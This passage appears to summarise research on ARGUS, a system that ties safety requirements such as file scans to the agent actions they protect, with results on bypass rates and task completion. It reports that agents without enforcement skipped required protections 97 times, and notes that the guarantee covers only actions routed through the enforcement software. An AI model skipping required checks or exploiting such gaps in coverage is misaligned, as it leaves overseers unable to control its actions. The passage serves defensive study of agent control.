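Ma and colleagues' system, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the action it protects. Before an upload, for instance, software confirms that a scan covers the exact contents of the file, whichever agent or tool is about to send it. The agent can replace a broken scanner but can't skip the scan. In 576 runs with this enforcement, no agent bypassed a required protection, while agents without it did so 97 times. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the enforcement software.

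Blocking alone often left the task unfinished. With faults present, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also gave it trusted guidance on how to meet the requirement. In the supplier report, a requirement on S8 could block the email unless the exact table in it had passed a check. The planner could still reorganise the rest of the plan.
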